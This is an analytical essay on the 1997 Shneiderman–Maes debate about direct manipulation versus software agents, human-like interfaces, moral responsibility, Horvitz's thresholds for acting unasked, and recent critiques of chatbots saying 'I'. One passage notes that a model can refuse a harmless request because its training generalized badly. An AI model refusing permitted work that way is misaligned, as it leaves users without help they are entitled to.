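# The Shneiderman–Maes debate and the case against human-like interface agents

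## What Shneiderman and Maes debated in 1997

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated whether people should operate computers themselves or delegate tasks to software that acts for them. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct operation, and Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended delegation. Both worked in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design their interfaces.

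In a related argument, Shneiderman opposed anthropomorphic design, which means giving a system human traits such as a face, a name, a personality or the word "I". He also opposed calling programs intelligent agents. In his view, both habits hide the people responsible for what computers do. He developed the point in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) and returned to it in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes buttons, menus and sliders for chatbots, partly to remove the suggestion of a human-like agent. Researchers on the other side also still refer to the 1997 debate. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studies people using commercial AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. It connects those products to what it calls the classic debate.

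Shneiderman and Maes debated in January 1997 at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and again in March at CHI, the main annual HCI conference, in Atlanta. The magazine *Interactions* printed excerpts from the January debate that November as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, by Shneiderman and Maes (1997). Jim Alty moderated that session, which gave each speaker fifteen minutes and a five-minute rebuttal, followed by about half an hour of questions and a short closing statement from each side. Jim Miller of Apple refereed the debate at CHI, which expected about 2,500 attendees. CHI 97's press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), acknowledged that successful agents were still very rare.

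Shneiderman ran Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory and had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. Maes had trained in artificial intelligence in Brussels and founded the Media Lab's Software Agents Group. She had also co-founded Firefly Network, one of the first companies to sell agent technology, so she had a commercial interest in the outcome of the debate. Shneiderman's colleague Chris Ahlberg was by then selling a product that grew out of research he and Shneiderman had done together.

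Shneiderman added a sidebar to the printed text about an episode in Atlanta. Maes had remarked that Shneiderman used an autofocus camera, which she took to be a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera as they spoke, and almost every picture came out blurred. He did not know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame, which fell on a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman assigned moral responsibility to himself for poor instruction, to Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps to the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback, but none to the camera.

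### Direct manipulation and FilmFinder

A direct-manipulation interface lets users act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a picture of a trash can. The older alternative was to type a command in exact syntax. Shneiderman's paper for the January conference, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, set out three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible throughout. Users point, drag or press labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Each operation is rapid, incremental and reversible, and users see its effect immediately.

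Shneiderman's main example was FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film that he and Ahlberg had published in 1994. It shows about 1,500 films as points on one screen. The horizontal axis gives the year of release, from 1920 to 1993, the vertical axis gives popularity in video-store rentals, and colour marks the type of film. A user with two hours free can drag a length slider to remove longer films, press a category button to see only dramas or only action films, and then zoom in on recent and popular titles. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear beside the points, and clicking one opens a card with a description and the actors. The display redraws within 100 milliseconds of every action, so the user sees the effect of a slider while moving it and can undo a bad choice by sliding back.

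Shneiderman summed up the method as overview first, then zooming and filtering, then details on demand. The overview matters most because it shows people possibilities they would not have thought to ask for. He illustrated this with a descendant of FilmFinder that displayed records of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. The vertical axis showed the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan, which the rules limited to 25. Many points were far above the limit. The display also had odd yellow lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. Clicking on the points showed that the youths had all come in on one day, in one county, on the same charge of narcotics possession, so the lines represented drug raids. Shneiderman told the audience that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything an eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

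The example is a good argument for overviews but a weaker one against agents, because it depends on somebody having already organized 4,700 cases into columns of ages, dates and charges. Maes was about to discuss information that nobody had organized this way.

For Shneiderman, the display also had a moral purpose. He said at the start that responsibility would be the central issue, by which he meant that users feel responsible for what they do with a system and are willing to answer for it. He argued that people who can see the whole field and predict what each action will do feel in control, and so can take responsibility for their decisions.

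### Software agents and Kasbah

Maes began by defining "software agent", because people were already using "agent" for too many things. She said a software agent differs from ordinary software in four ways. It is personalized, with a record of one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, and can bring something to the user's attention without being asked. It is long-lived, and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, and its record changes as the user's interests change.

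Letizia, a program built by Maes's colleague Henry Lieberman, shows the four together. It ran alongside a web browser and extracted the common keywords from every page the user visited. It then followed links from the current page to a certain depth and pointed out pages that matched those keywords. If someone who had read a lot about scuba diving visited an entertainment site, Letizia would point out pages about diving in Florida a few links away. Letizia is also an interface agent, a software agent that helps a person use an application. Maes explained that such a program works like somebody looking over the user's shoulder, who notices habits and offers to take over some of the tasks.

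Maes chose the word "agent" with travel agents in mind, who buy a ticket based on what they know about a client. She told Edge, an online magazine, that she also chose it because it reminds people that delegating a job always carries the risk that it will not be done quite as they would have done it themselves.

Maes's most concrete example was Kasbah, an online marketplace for second-hand books and music where software agents bought and sold for their owners. She described how an owner would instruct an agent to sell a CD, U2's *The Joshua Tree*. The owner sets an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months. The owner also chooses a bargaining style, in this case a tough one that holds the price until the two months are almost over and then lowers it.

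With those instructions, the program won't sell for $10 in the third week, because the asking price is still $12. It may well sell for $10 in the last days, as the price falls towards $9, but it won't sell for $8.50 on any day. The buyer may also be using a program, and neither owner has to be present. As Maes put it, nobody has to waste time trying to make ten dollars. Her group had tested the system with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 across MIT. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998), a thesis that Maes supervised, describes the later version, whose agents negotiated and closed deals for their owners.

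Kasbah only partly fits Maes's own definition of an agent. The selling agent is long-lived and acts without prompting, but in this example it learns nothing about the owner's tastes; the owner has typed in two prices, a deadline and a strategy. Chavez and Maes write in *Kasbah* that users specify parameters to guide and constrain the agent. In his paper, Shneiderman was sceptical of programs that would work out what people want from vague statements of their goals, whereas a form with two prices and a date is close to the control panels he recommended. The remaining disagreement in this case is about the sale happening while the owner is away, and a sale to a stranger is harder to undo than moving a slider.

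### Different users and different tasks

Maes thought that much of the disagreement arose because she and Shneiderman had different users in mind. She said his were professionals doing well-structured tasks with well-organized information, while hers had little training and might spend a couple of hours a week on the web, where something could be in one place one day and gone the next. She doubted that anyone could draw a useful picture of the web.

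Most of the software Shneiderman showed that afternoon was for trained users. Besides the juvenile-justice records, he presented LifeLines, which lays out a person's case history or medical history on one screen, and a browser for the National Library of Medicine's cross-sectional images of the human body. But he also showed FilmFinder, which anyone who rents videos could use. Maes too had built software to help untrained people choose films, so the two must have differed there over how much of the choosing they expected people to want to do. Maes said a little later that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion.

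Their examples differed more clearly in how much harm a mistake could do. An audience member asked how either approach would work in a cockpit or a hospital, where decisions are urgent and users make mistakes. Maes answered that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors did little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. She expected that agents that were always right would be very hard to build, but saw many uses in which they did not need to be. Shneiderman, citing experience with cockpits and nuclear control rooms, said that operators tend to switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. He added that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. Maes's defence of agents in 1997 was therefore limited to uses where a bad result meant a wasted click or a CD sold for a dollar less than it might have fetched.

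Neither Shneiderman nor Maes had much evidence for choosing between direct manipulation and agents, and neither presented a trial in which the same people did the same work with both. Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house-hunting than with typed natural-language queries, but that comparison did not include agents. As evidence for agents, he could point to EAGER, Allen Cypher's program that watched for repeated actions and, on finding two similar sequences, showed a small smiling cat offering to finish the job. Cypher had tried it with seven people on two tasks, and the results were encouraging but proved difficult to extend. In his closing statement, Shneiderman pleaded with the agent researchers to run studies of real users doing real tasks.

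### How far they agreed

The two positions looked further apart in writing than in live debate. In her statement for the abstract of the March session, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes wrote that for untrained consumers direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". But in January she had told the audience that agents complemented direct manipulation and were not an alternative to it. An agent works through an application much as its user does, so the application still needs a good interface, and the user must be able to bypass the agent. She also sketched a joint product, a version of FilmFinder in which an agent would highlight the regions of the display likely to interest that particular user.

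Maes also denied that agents had to be human-like. She said that most had no face or character, and that most did not use natural language. She told Edge that personification was an "orthogonal" issue, a separate decision for each agent's designer. Shneiderman, who held that human-like designs mislead both designers and users, welcomed this as a change of mind. He read out an older passage of hers about agents appearing on screen as living entities with facial expressions, then said that there were two Pattie Maeses and that he preferred the new one. She replied that the passage came from her laboratory's separate work on animated characters, which had less and less to do with software agents.

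For his part, Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He now distinguished the interface, which users want to be predictable and controllable, from the algorithms beneath it, which may adapt freely as long as users can still foresee what their actions will do. A driver turns the key and presses the pedal in the same way every day, while the engine's computer adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture. He conceded less than it seemed, because the engine example already appears in the paper he wrote for the conference. The new part was that he counted one of Maes's techniques among the acceptable algorithms.

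Firefly, the recommendation service from Maes's company, used collaborative filtering. Users told it which films or restaurants they liked and disliked. The program compared each user's ratings with everyone else's, found the people with the most similar tastes, and recommended things they liked that the user had not yet tried. It contained no knowledge of food or film. Maes, who grew up in Europe and enjoyed eating kidneys and brains, wanted restaurant recommendations from people who shared that taste. An average of all diners' ratings would have been useless to her.

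Both speakers praised Firefly but disagreed about whether it contained an agent. Shneiderman had searched the website for agents and found only that the company had once been called Agents, Inc. He saw a lovely direct-manipulation interface where people made choices by clicking. Maes answered that the agent was there but had no picture. It kept track of each user's preferences, notified people of changes that might interest them and suggested other users they might want to talk to. Shneiderman's description leaves out the notifications, which arrive unasked and so are not the visible result of a user's action. But if users didn't need the word "agent" to understand the service, he had some reason to ask what the word was for.

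Shneiderman and Maes also both expected little from speech. Shneiderman thought it suited particular groups, such as disabled users and people whose hands are busy, while Maes found it ambiguous and low in bandwidth. Shneiderman also said that natural-language interfaces had not succeeded, citing products that had left the market. These judgements have not held up well. By 2021 he was calling voice interfaces a consumer success, and he now designs control panels for chatbots, which people normally use by typing in natural language.

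When someone asked whether the two approaches would merge into a "Shneider-Maes", both speakers said the discussion had moved. Another questioner pressed Shneiderman on whether accepting any automation would lead him towards agents. He declined to discuss it in those terms, and replied that he favoured more automation wherever it made people more productive and preserved their sense of control and their responsibility. He later wrote in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that the disagreement had started from the question of control.

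### The panels of 2017 and 2021

Shneiderman and Maes met again at CHI in Denver in May 2017, on a panel with Umer Farooq, Jonathan Grudin and Xiangshi Ren (Microsoft Research, 2017). The year before, in *Human-Computer Integration*, Farooq and Grudin had argued that interaction was giving way to a partnership in which people and software both act autonomously. The panel's abstract, *Human Computer Integration versus Powerful Tools*, starts from J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 forecast that computing would pass from interaction through symbiosis to ultra-intelligent machines. The panel's question was whether symbiosis, or integration, had arrived and was desirable, or whether designers should prefer powerful tools that extend what people can do. The abstract also mentions that integration might weaken people's control and make machines less predictable, which had been Shneiderman's worry about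 agents twenty years earlier. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Human-Computer Integration*, Semertzidis, Fang and colleagues (2022), including Maes, found that each theorist now meant something different by the term.

At CHI 2021, Wang, Maes and colleagues (2021) applied the question to AI in *Designing AI to Work WITH or FOR People?*. They asked whether designers should think of AI systems as collaborators or as "supertools", and which metaphor better supports work and play. "Supertools" is Shneiderman's word for highly automated software that stays under its user's control. Shneiderman had already answered in the essay for Issues in Science and Technology, where he expected future technologies to be supertools and "active appliances" more often than teammates, partners or collaborators.

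## Shneiderman's case against human-like machines and agent language

Shneiderman prefers supertools to teammates because of his view of who is responsible for what a computer does. He argues that people can answer for a system's results when they can predict and control it. Human-like design makes a system harder to predict and control, and so does agent language, which describes the machine as acting or deciding, as in "the AI refused". Agent language also names the wrong actor. Shneiderman concludes that both make it harder to see which people are morally or legally responsible when something goes wrong.

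Shneiderman has stated the first premise in two ways. In his 1997 conference paper, he meant that people feel responsible once they have mastery over a system. In his 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he reversed the order, arguing that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they, and not the machines, are responsible for the outcome. Here he means moral responsibility, and perhaps legal responsibility too. On the earlier version, someone with a confusing interface simply feels less responsible, while on the later one they must still answer for the result, and the designer has treated them unfairly. Only the later version fits his conclusion that design can hide who is responsible, because that requires somebody to be responsible regardless of how anyone feels.

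### The charges of 1997

In his rebuttal to Maes, Shneiderman said that anthropomorphic design misleads designers, deceives users, makes people more anxious about computers, interferes with predictability, reduces control and undermines users' sense of responsibility. He said it also destroys their sense of accomplishment, because they want to feel that they did the job, "not some magical agent".

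Shneiderman gave the most detail on the first charge. In his published debate with Maes, he told the audience that words such as "smart", "expert" and "agent" lead designers to leave out important things. He said a leading AI researcher had told him that thirty years of work on planning programs had largely been wasted for lack of attention to the interface. Users would say a program was great but they wanted to change some parameters, and the designers had given them no way to do it.

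The conference paper explains how anxiety might arise. If a program rearranges its menus to suit what it has inferred about a user, the user has to stop to see what changed, cannot tell what will change next, and may not know how to restore the old arrangement. Asking permission first helps, but it interrupts the work. This account of how surprises reduce control is plausible, but it applies to any adaptive software, including software with no face or name, so it does little to support the case against human-like interfaces in particular.

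In his closing statement, Shneiderman said that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines human moral responsibility, and that he could produce numerous press articles that held the computer responsible. In his view, either programmers or operators cause computer failures. He also complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for software running on their behalf, but she did not see why the problem was specific to agents. They therefore agreed that people are responsible, but differed over whether the word "agent" changes how people assign blame. Neither cited any experiments on that question, though it is an empirical one.

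Shneiderman took the blurred photographs from Atlanta as a warning that agents don't always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. The episode illustrates poor feedback well, but it is weak evidence that agent language hides the people responsible for a machine, since Shneiderman readily divided the moral responsibility among three human parties even though Maes had called the camera a kind of agent.

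### Human control and automation as separate scales

Designers had long treated human control and automation as opposite ends of a single scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked systems on ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The standard levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objected that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. He admitted that his own textbook had repeated the idea. He proposed separate scales for human control and automation, and argued that designers should often aim high on both.

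A phone camera offers both a lot of automation and a lot of user control. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but it also shows the picture before the user takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to correct the focus. Wexelblat had neither a preview nor a way to make this kind of correction in 1997.

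Some products call for mostly automation or mostly human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Either automation or human control can also be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in overriding it. To prevent excessive human control, he recommends interlocks such as the one that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut above 600°F. MCAS is probably his most serious case, and it supports his views on prediction and control. But it had no human traits, so people can also lose the ability to predict and control systems that are not human-like.

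Shneiderman worked through four designs for giving patients pain medication:

- A morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- An automated machine chooses doses from the time of day and body sensors, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.
- A hand-held trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
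- In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but machine learning helps choose the dose, the patient can get an explanation of the limits, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

The patient may not have more control in the last design than in the third. The size of each dose now depends on a model the patient cannot see, so the patient may have lost some control by Shneiderman's 1997 standard of predictability. Much of the added control belongs to the hospital staff. "High human control" can therefore mean control by someone other than the user, and in that case the staff may bear more moral responsibility than the patient. Shneiderman acknowledged that the field still lacked objective measures of control and autonomy. But the two scales remain in use, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents their separation as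 his key insight.

### Four pairs of metaphors

Shneiderman argues that designers keep making machines in human form because they confuse two goals of AI research, emulating human behaviour and building useful applications. He accepted both goals as valuable in a 2020 paper, which he summarised in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an online guide to his book (Shneiderman, 2022). But he objected to applying lessons from the first goal to the second, where comprehensible and predictable products might serve people better.

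He offers designers four pairs of metaphors: an intelligent agent or a supertool, a teammate or a tele-operated device, an autonomous system or a control centre, and a social robot or an appliance. He usually prefers the second in each pair. A surgical robot, for instance, is a tele-operated device that lets a surgeon make more precise incisions, and NASA runs its Mars rovers from control centres. To illustrate the last pair, he considers an older person who needs help after meals in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology. Conventional AI might lead to a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher. Shneiderman would build a small dishwasher into or beside the table, so the person could slide the plates in without waiting for a robot.

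Some products fit both sides of a pair. Shneiderman's good examples include programmable thermostats that use machine learning to fit a household's schedule. Such a thermostat is personalized, adaptive and long-lived, and it adjusts the heating without being asked, so it comes close to meeting Maes's definition of a software agent. Shneiderman finds it acceptable because residents can see the current temperature and the setting, and can change the setting. If that is the reason, his approval depends mostly on the visible controls, and the choice between "agent" and "appliance" matters mainly for how people talk about the product.

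Shneiderman also objects to agent language because he holds that computers are never morally or legally liable, so wording that treats one as a responsible party is factually wrong as well as poor style. His legal claim matches current practice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing frameworks assign responsibility to persons and organizations, not to tools. His position does not settle which person or organization should be held responsible in a given case.

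### Flight recorders, incident reports and outside oversight

His book makes fifteen recommendations for governing AI, in three groups: engineering practices for software teams, management that builds a safety culture, and independent oversight.

Shneiderman's main engineering proposal is to put the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder in every robot, and activity logs in many other AI systems, so that people can examine failures and near misses afterwards. Investigators can use a flight data recorder to reconstruct what the aircraft and crew did before a crash. Logs can also help to undo harm. In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman observed that when trading algorithms cause a sudden market crash, managers with adequate records of the trades can often repair the damage.

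Safety culture depends on people reporting what goes wrong, including near misses. Shneiderman's models are the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting system for aviation safety and the Food and Drug Administration's system for adverse events. For AI, he pointed to the Partnership on AI's incident database, which had more than a thousand entries by early 2021. He also wants company leaders to show commitment to safety, budget for it and hire risk-assessment professionals.

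Shneiderman admired the National Transportation Safety Board as a model of oversight. It investigates transport accidents in the United States, and industry takes its recommendations seriously. He found the idea of a National Algorithms Safety Board appealing, but thought it more realistic for existing agencies to improve their ability to investigate. He also saw roles for accounting firms, which can audit AI systems, and for insurers, which compensate for failures.

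These are the most practical parts of his programme, and they don't depend on his views about human-likeness. A regulator could require an activity log from a chatbot with a name and a cheerful personality as easily as from a control panel. A log would also help identify the people responsible, morally or legally, even if newspapers attributed the action to "the AI".

### The failed products

Shneiderman also argued from the commercial failure of several human-like products by 1997, telling the audience that the anthropomorphic interface was "not to be the future of computing". He cited chatty bank tellers, Microsoft Bob and Postal Buddy, a network of 183 kiosks offering post-office services. He also mentioned Apple's Knowledge Navigator, in which a bow-tied young man served as a computerized assistant, though this was a concept video and never went on sale. Clippy, the animated paper clip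 in Microsoft Office, later became another standard example of a failed human-like interface.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the products were also weak at their tasks. Bob put simple household programs inside a cartoon house, and people who wanted a good word processor could buy one. Clippy kept offering to help people with letters after they had refused, so it lacked the adaptiveness that Maes considered essential to an agent. A kiosk may fail because of its location, prices or services. Shneiderman's own list of natural-language failures includes Symantec's Q&A and AI Corporation's Intellect, which answered typed questions about databases without any cartoon character and also disappeared.

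The bank tellers are better evidence, because plain cash machines did the same job and survived. But a chatty machine is also slower, and customers in a queue may have minded the delay more than the personality. Separating the two effects would have required offering the same service at the same speed with and without the human traits. Shneiderman's forecast has held up poorly, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had billions of monthly users between them by late 2025, according to Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*. But their popularity doesn't answer his moral objection, because a product can sell very well and still leave people unsure who is responsible for it.

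### Chatbots that use "I"

In December 2025 the *New York Times* published an article by Kashmir Hill asking why AI chatbots use the word "I". Shneiderman told her that the desire to make machines seem human was a "zombie idea" that would not die. His example, which FlowingData quotes from the article, was a refusal he had received from ChatGPT in 2023: "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He thought the reply should make clear who was responsible, and proposed that it begin by saying that "GPT-4 has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond" to such requests.

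The new wording drops the apology and the "I", and attributes the refusal to a company's choice. Somebody who thinks the refusal is unreasonable now knows whom to complain to. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* draws the same contrast between writing that a system "decided" and writing that a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Early versions of ChatGPT partly did this, with replies that began "As a large language model trained by OpenAI". AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here’s why* calls these disclaimers mildly annoying but helpful, because they reminded people they were talking to a bot.

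Shneiderman's sentence would not be accurate for every refusal, however. A model can refuse a harmless request because its training has generalized badly, and it would then be wrong to say that OpenAI "designed" it "so that it does not respond". If a shop runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model and tells it to discuss only the shop's products, the shop has chosen which requests it refuses. An accurate message would have to name different parties in different cases, and the software may not have the information to do so. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the "I". Hindi (2025) reports in *Robert*, a university news item, that Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan told the *Times* that users' dependence on chatbots was a problem but "good for business".

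Several publications from 2026 share Shneiderman's complaint about language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. Talk of the car's poor judgement draws attention away from its developers, the company and the operators. Calls to punish a "rogue" chatbot by deleting it make the same mistake. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that such talk also lets big technology companies control the debate about regulation. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) found that human-like roles can obscure responsibility for advice and harms, particularly in mental health care. The review shows that this worry is common among ethicists, but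 it cannot show how often users are actually confused about who is answerable.

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to Shneiderman's whole position. They object that a chatbot usually gives one confident answer where a search engine would show many sources, and that its cooperative manner hides the fact that the answer can be disputed. They think a chatbot's "I" and "me" are designed to create the illusion of a conversation partner. Their alternatives include sliders, rule-based editors, structured queries and tools built for a single task, with natural language as an extra. They cite Anthropic's Claude Design, where users edit a generated canvas by direct manipulation, as an existing example. They accept that conversation suits some people, such as language learners and users with certain disabilities, and that the long-term effects of chatbots still need study. Their claim that delegating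 judgement to machines can reduce people's sense of personal responsibility is unsupported, because the paper they cite for it, by Cai and Mattingly, is about unstable work schedules and racial disparities in earnings.

In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, So, Cheng and Murthy (2026) concentrate on the look of the chat window. Turn-taking, blinking dots and artificial "thinking" delays all imitate a messaging app, while in January 2026 Claude's warning that it is an AI and can make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. They want interfaces that reveal the labour, data and infrastructure behind a model and present responsibility as shared among users, designers and institutions. They suggest using the pause before an answer to show an animation about how the model works. Shneiderman would probably welcome the aim, but he wants interfaces that people can master quickly, whereas So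 and colleagues are willing to make chatbots less smooth to use if that makes people think.

The newer critics also worry more than Shneiderman did about users being blamed. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) separates anthropomorphism, in which users ascribe human qualities to a system, from "anthropomimesis", in which designers supply the cues that invite them to. A company that builds a warm, attentive companion and then blames users for getting attached is blaming the wrong party. Ghosh and colleagues borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where moral responsibility falls on the end user of a system that its makers present as autonomous.

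## The case for delegation and for human-like assistants

Maes argued that people needed software agents because human attention was scarce. In her published debate with Shneiderman, she compared the computers of 1997 with those of twenty years earlier, when nothing on a computer changed unless its user changed it. By 1997, computers were connected to a network that other people changed constantly. The typical user had also changed, from a trained professional to a consumer who couldn't program a video recorder, and people were using computers for more and more tasks. Maes argued that anyone whose workload keeps growing must eventually delegate, as professors do when they give students work they could do themselves but don't have time for.

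MIT News had described the same problem in 1995. Users had to click or choose from a menu for almost every task, which took too much time and attention. Maes expected them to control their computers more loosely. In her 1995 *Scientific American* essay, *Intelligent Software*, she imagined an e-mail agent whose user always forwarded messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. The agent would detect the pattern and offer to forward the messages itself.

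Some programs from Maes's laboratory did things that users would not have thought of doing. The Remembrance Agent displayed earlier messages from the sender of the e-mail on screen, in case the user had forgotten to answer one. Yenta extracted keywords from a user's e-mail and files, compared them with other users' keywords, and introduced people who shared a rare interest. Shneiderman claimed a similar benefit for his overviews, but users have to examine an overview themselves, and Maes was thinking of people who had no time to do that.

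Maes was right that nobody would draw a usable map of the whole web, but for most of the next twenty-five years people coped with the overload mainly through search engines rather than agents. Search engines rank pages automatically but leave the user to start each search and choose from the results. Delegating the ranking was enough for many purposes, so her claim that people would have to delegate whole tasks was too strong for that period.

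### The car mechanic

Some critics told Maes that a good enough interface would make agents unnecessary. She replied that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it, because she wanted someone else to do it. This is a good reply to Shneiderman, whose sliders make a task easier but still leave it to the user.

Maes used the same car-repair example to answer two other objections. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that agents make their users stupid. Maes accepted that she would never learn about cars, but thought this was fine as long as she could always call a motor association, since she wanted to learn other things. The other objection was that delegating means giving up all control. Maes answered that she gives up control only over the details. She tells the mechanic which part to fix and doesn't mind how it is done, as long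 as the result is more or less satisfactory.

Comparing an agent to a mechanic explains how delegation saves attention better than it explains who is responsible for mistakes. A customer can ask a mechanic to explain a bad repair or sue over it, but nobody can sue a program. When Maes replied to Shneiderman that people should take responsibility for their agents, she didn't specify whether she meant moral or legal responsibility. Either way, she expected an agent's owner to take more responsibility than most people would expect of a customer whose mechanic fitted the brakes badly.

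Maes had some reason to doubt that the problem was specific to agents, since people can also ask who should answer for the result of a faulty spreadsheet. But an agent, by her own definition, learns, takes initiative and keeps running in its owner's absence. It can therefore do things the owner did not foresee, and people usually bear less moral blame for what they could not foresee. The selling agents in Kasbah, her online marketplace, largely avoided this difficulty because each owner set a minimum price in advance, but it would remain for an agent that inferred the minimum from its owner's e-mail.

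Maes's two conditions for a good agent, understanding and control, would bring her position closer to Shneiderman's. Users must understand what the agent does and where its limits lie, so that they can trust it, and they must be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. One of her slides recommended letting users see the agent's model of them. Shneiderman liked the slide but said he didn't see most agent researchers doing this. Maes's wording of the second condition is a little loose, because people can feel in control of a program they do not control. She had been more exact in a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, where she said an agent's autonomy should depend on how serious a mistake would be in the particular task.

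### Horvitz's threshold for acting unasked

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to calculate such an adjustment. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) cited the debate and argued for combining the two approaches in a mixed-initiative interface, where either the user or the software can take the next step. He thought existing agents guessed badly at what users wanted, chose bad moments to act, and gave users too few ways to correct the results. His twelve principles included offering real value over doing the job by hand, letting users start and stop the service easily, and doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain.

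Horvitz tested the principles in LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an e-mail, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained LookOut's text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not identify an exact time in the message, it displayed the most likely day, week or month. It also waited longer to offer help when a message was long, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read longer messages.

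To decide between acting and waiting, Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes. The software either acts or waits, and the user either wants the service or does not. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and −1 if not. Waiting is worth 0 if the user wants an appointment, who must then make it by hand, and 1 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants one, then:

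Expected value of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Expected value of waiting = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

These are equal when 2p − 1 = 1 − p, or p = 2/3, so the software should act unasked only when the probability is above two-thirds.

More generally, the threshold is C / (B + C), where B is the advantage of acting over waiting when the user wants the service, and C is the advantage of waiting over acting when the user does not. In the example, B is 1 and C is 2. If the software buys things instead of filling in calendars, an unwanted action might be worth −9, which would raise C to 10 and the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%.

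The software can also ask the user, which is usually worth less than acting correctly, because it interrupts, but more than acting wrongly. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the appointment and 0.6 if not. With the original values for acting and waiting, the software should wait if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 1/3, ask if it is between 1/3 and 8/9, and act if it is above 8/9. A refusal is also evidence about what the user wants, so a program that learned from refusals would offer help less often after each one, but Clippy did not do this.

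LookOut let users set either the values or the two thresholds, the kind of adjustable parameters Shneiderman had accused AI designers of leaving out. However, the calculation covers less than a present-day AI agent would need. An e-mail sent to the wrong person can harm the recipient as well as the user, and a designer would have to add that harm to the calculation deliberately. The calculation also concerns uncertainty about what the user wants, but an agent can understand the goal and still do a twenty-step task badly. Horvitz reported timing data from several users but no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so he did not supply the kind of trial Shneiderman had asked for. His framework has still lasted, and Mutlu calls it foundational for proactive systems in slides for an interaction design course.

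LookOut also supports Maes's claim that making an agent human-like is a separate decision from delegating work to it. Its scheduling worked through ordinary windows, but users could turn on an animated character that spoke and listened for answers such as "yes" or "go away". Horvitz wanted the character to behave like a courteous butler, and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

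### Social responses to computers

Maes agreed in 1997 that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible, so the argument for human-like design has come mostly from other people. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University made an early case for it in *The Media Equation* (1996), arguing that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different one, as if to avoid being rude.

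An audience member at the 1997 debate cited Stanford research to argue that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphizing it, and predicted that Shneiderman would tell designers to avoid speech. Shneiderman defended his doubts about speech, arguing that speaking uses working memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing interferes less. He did not answer the point about anthropomorphism.

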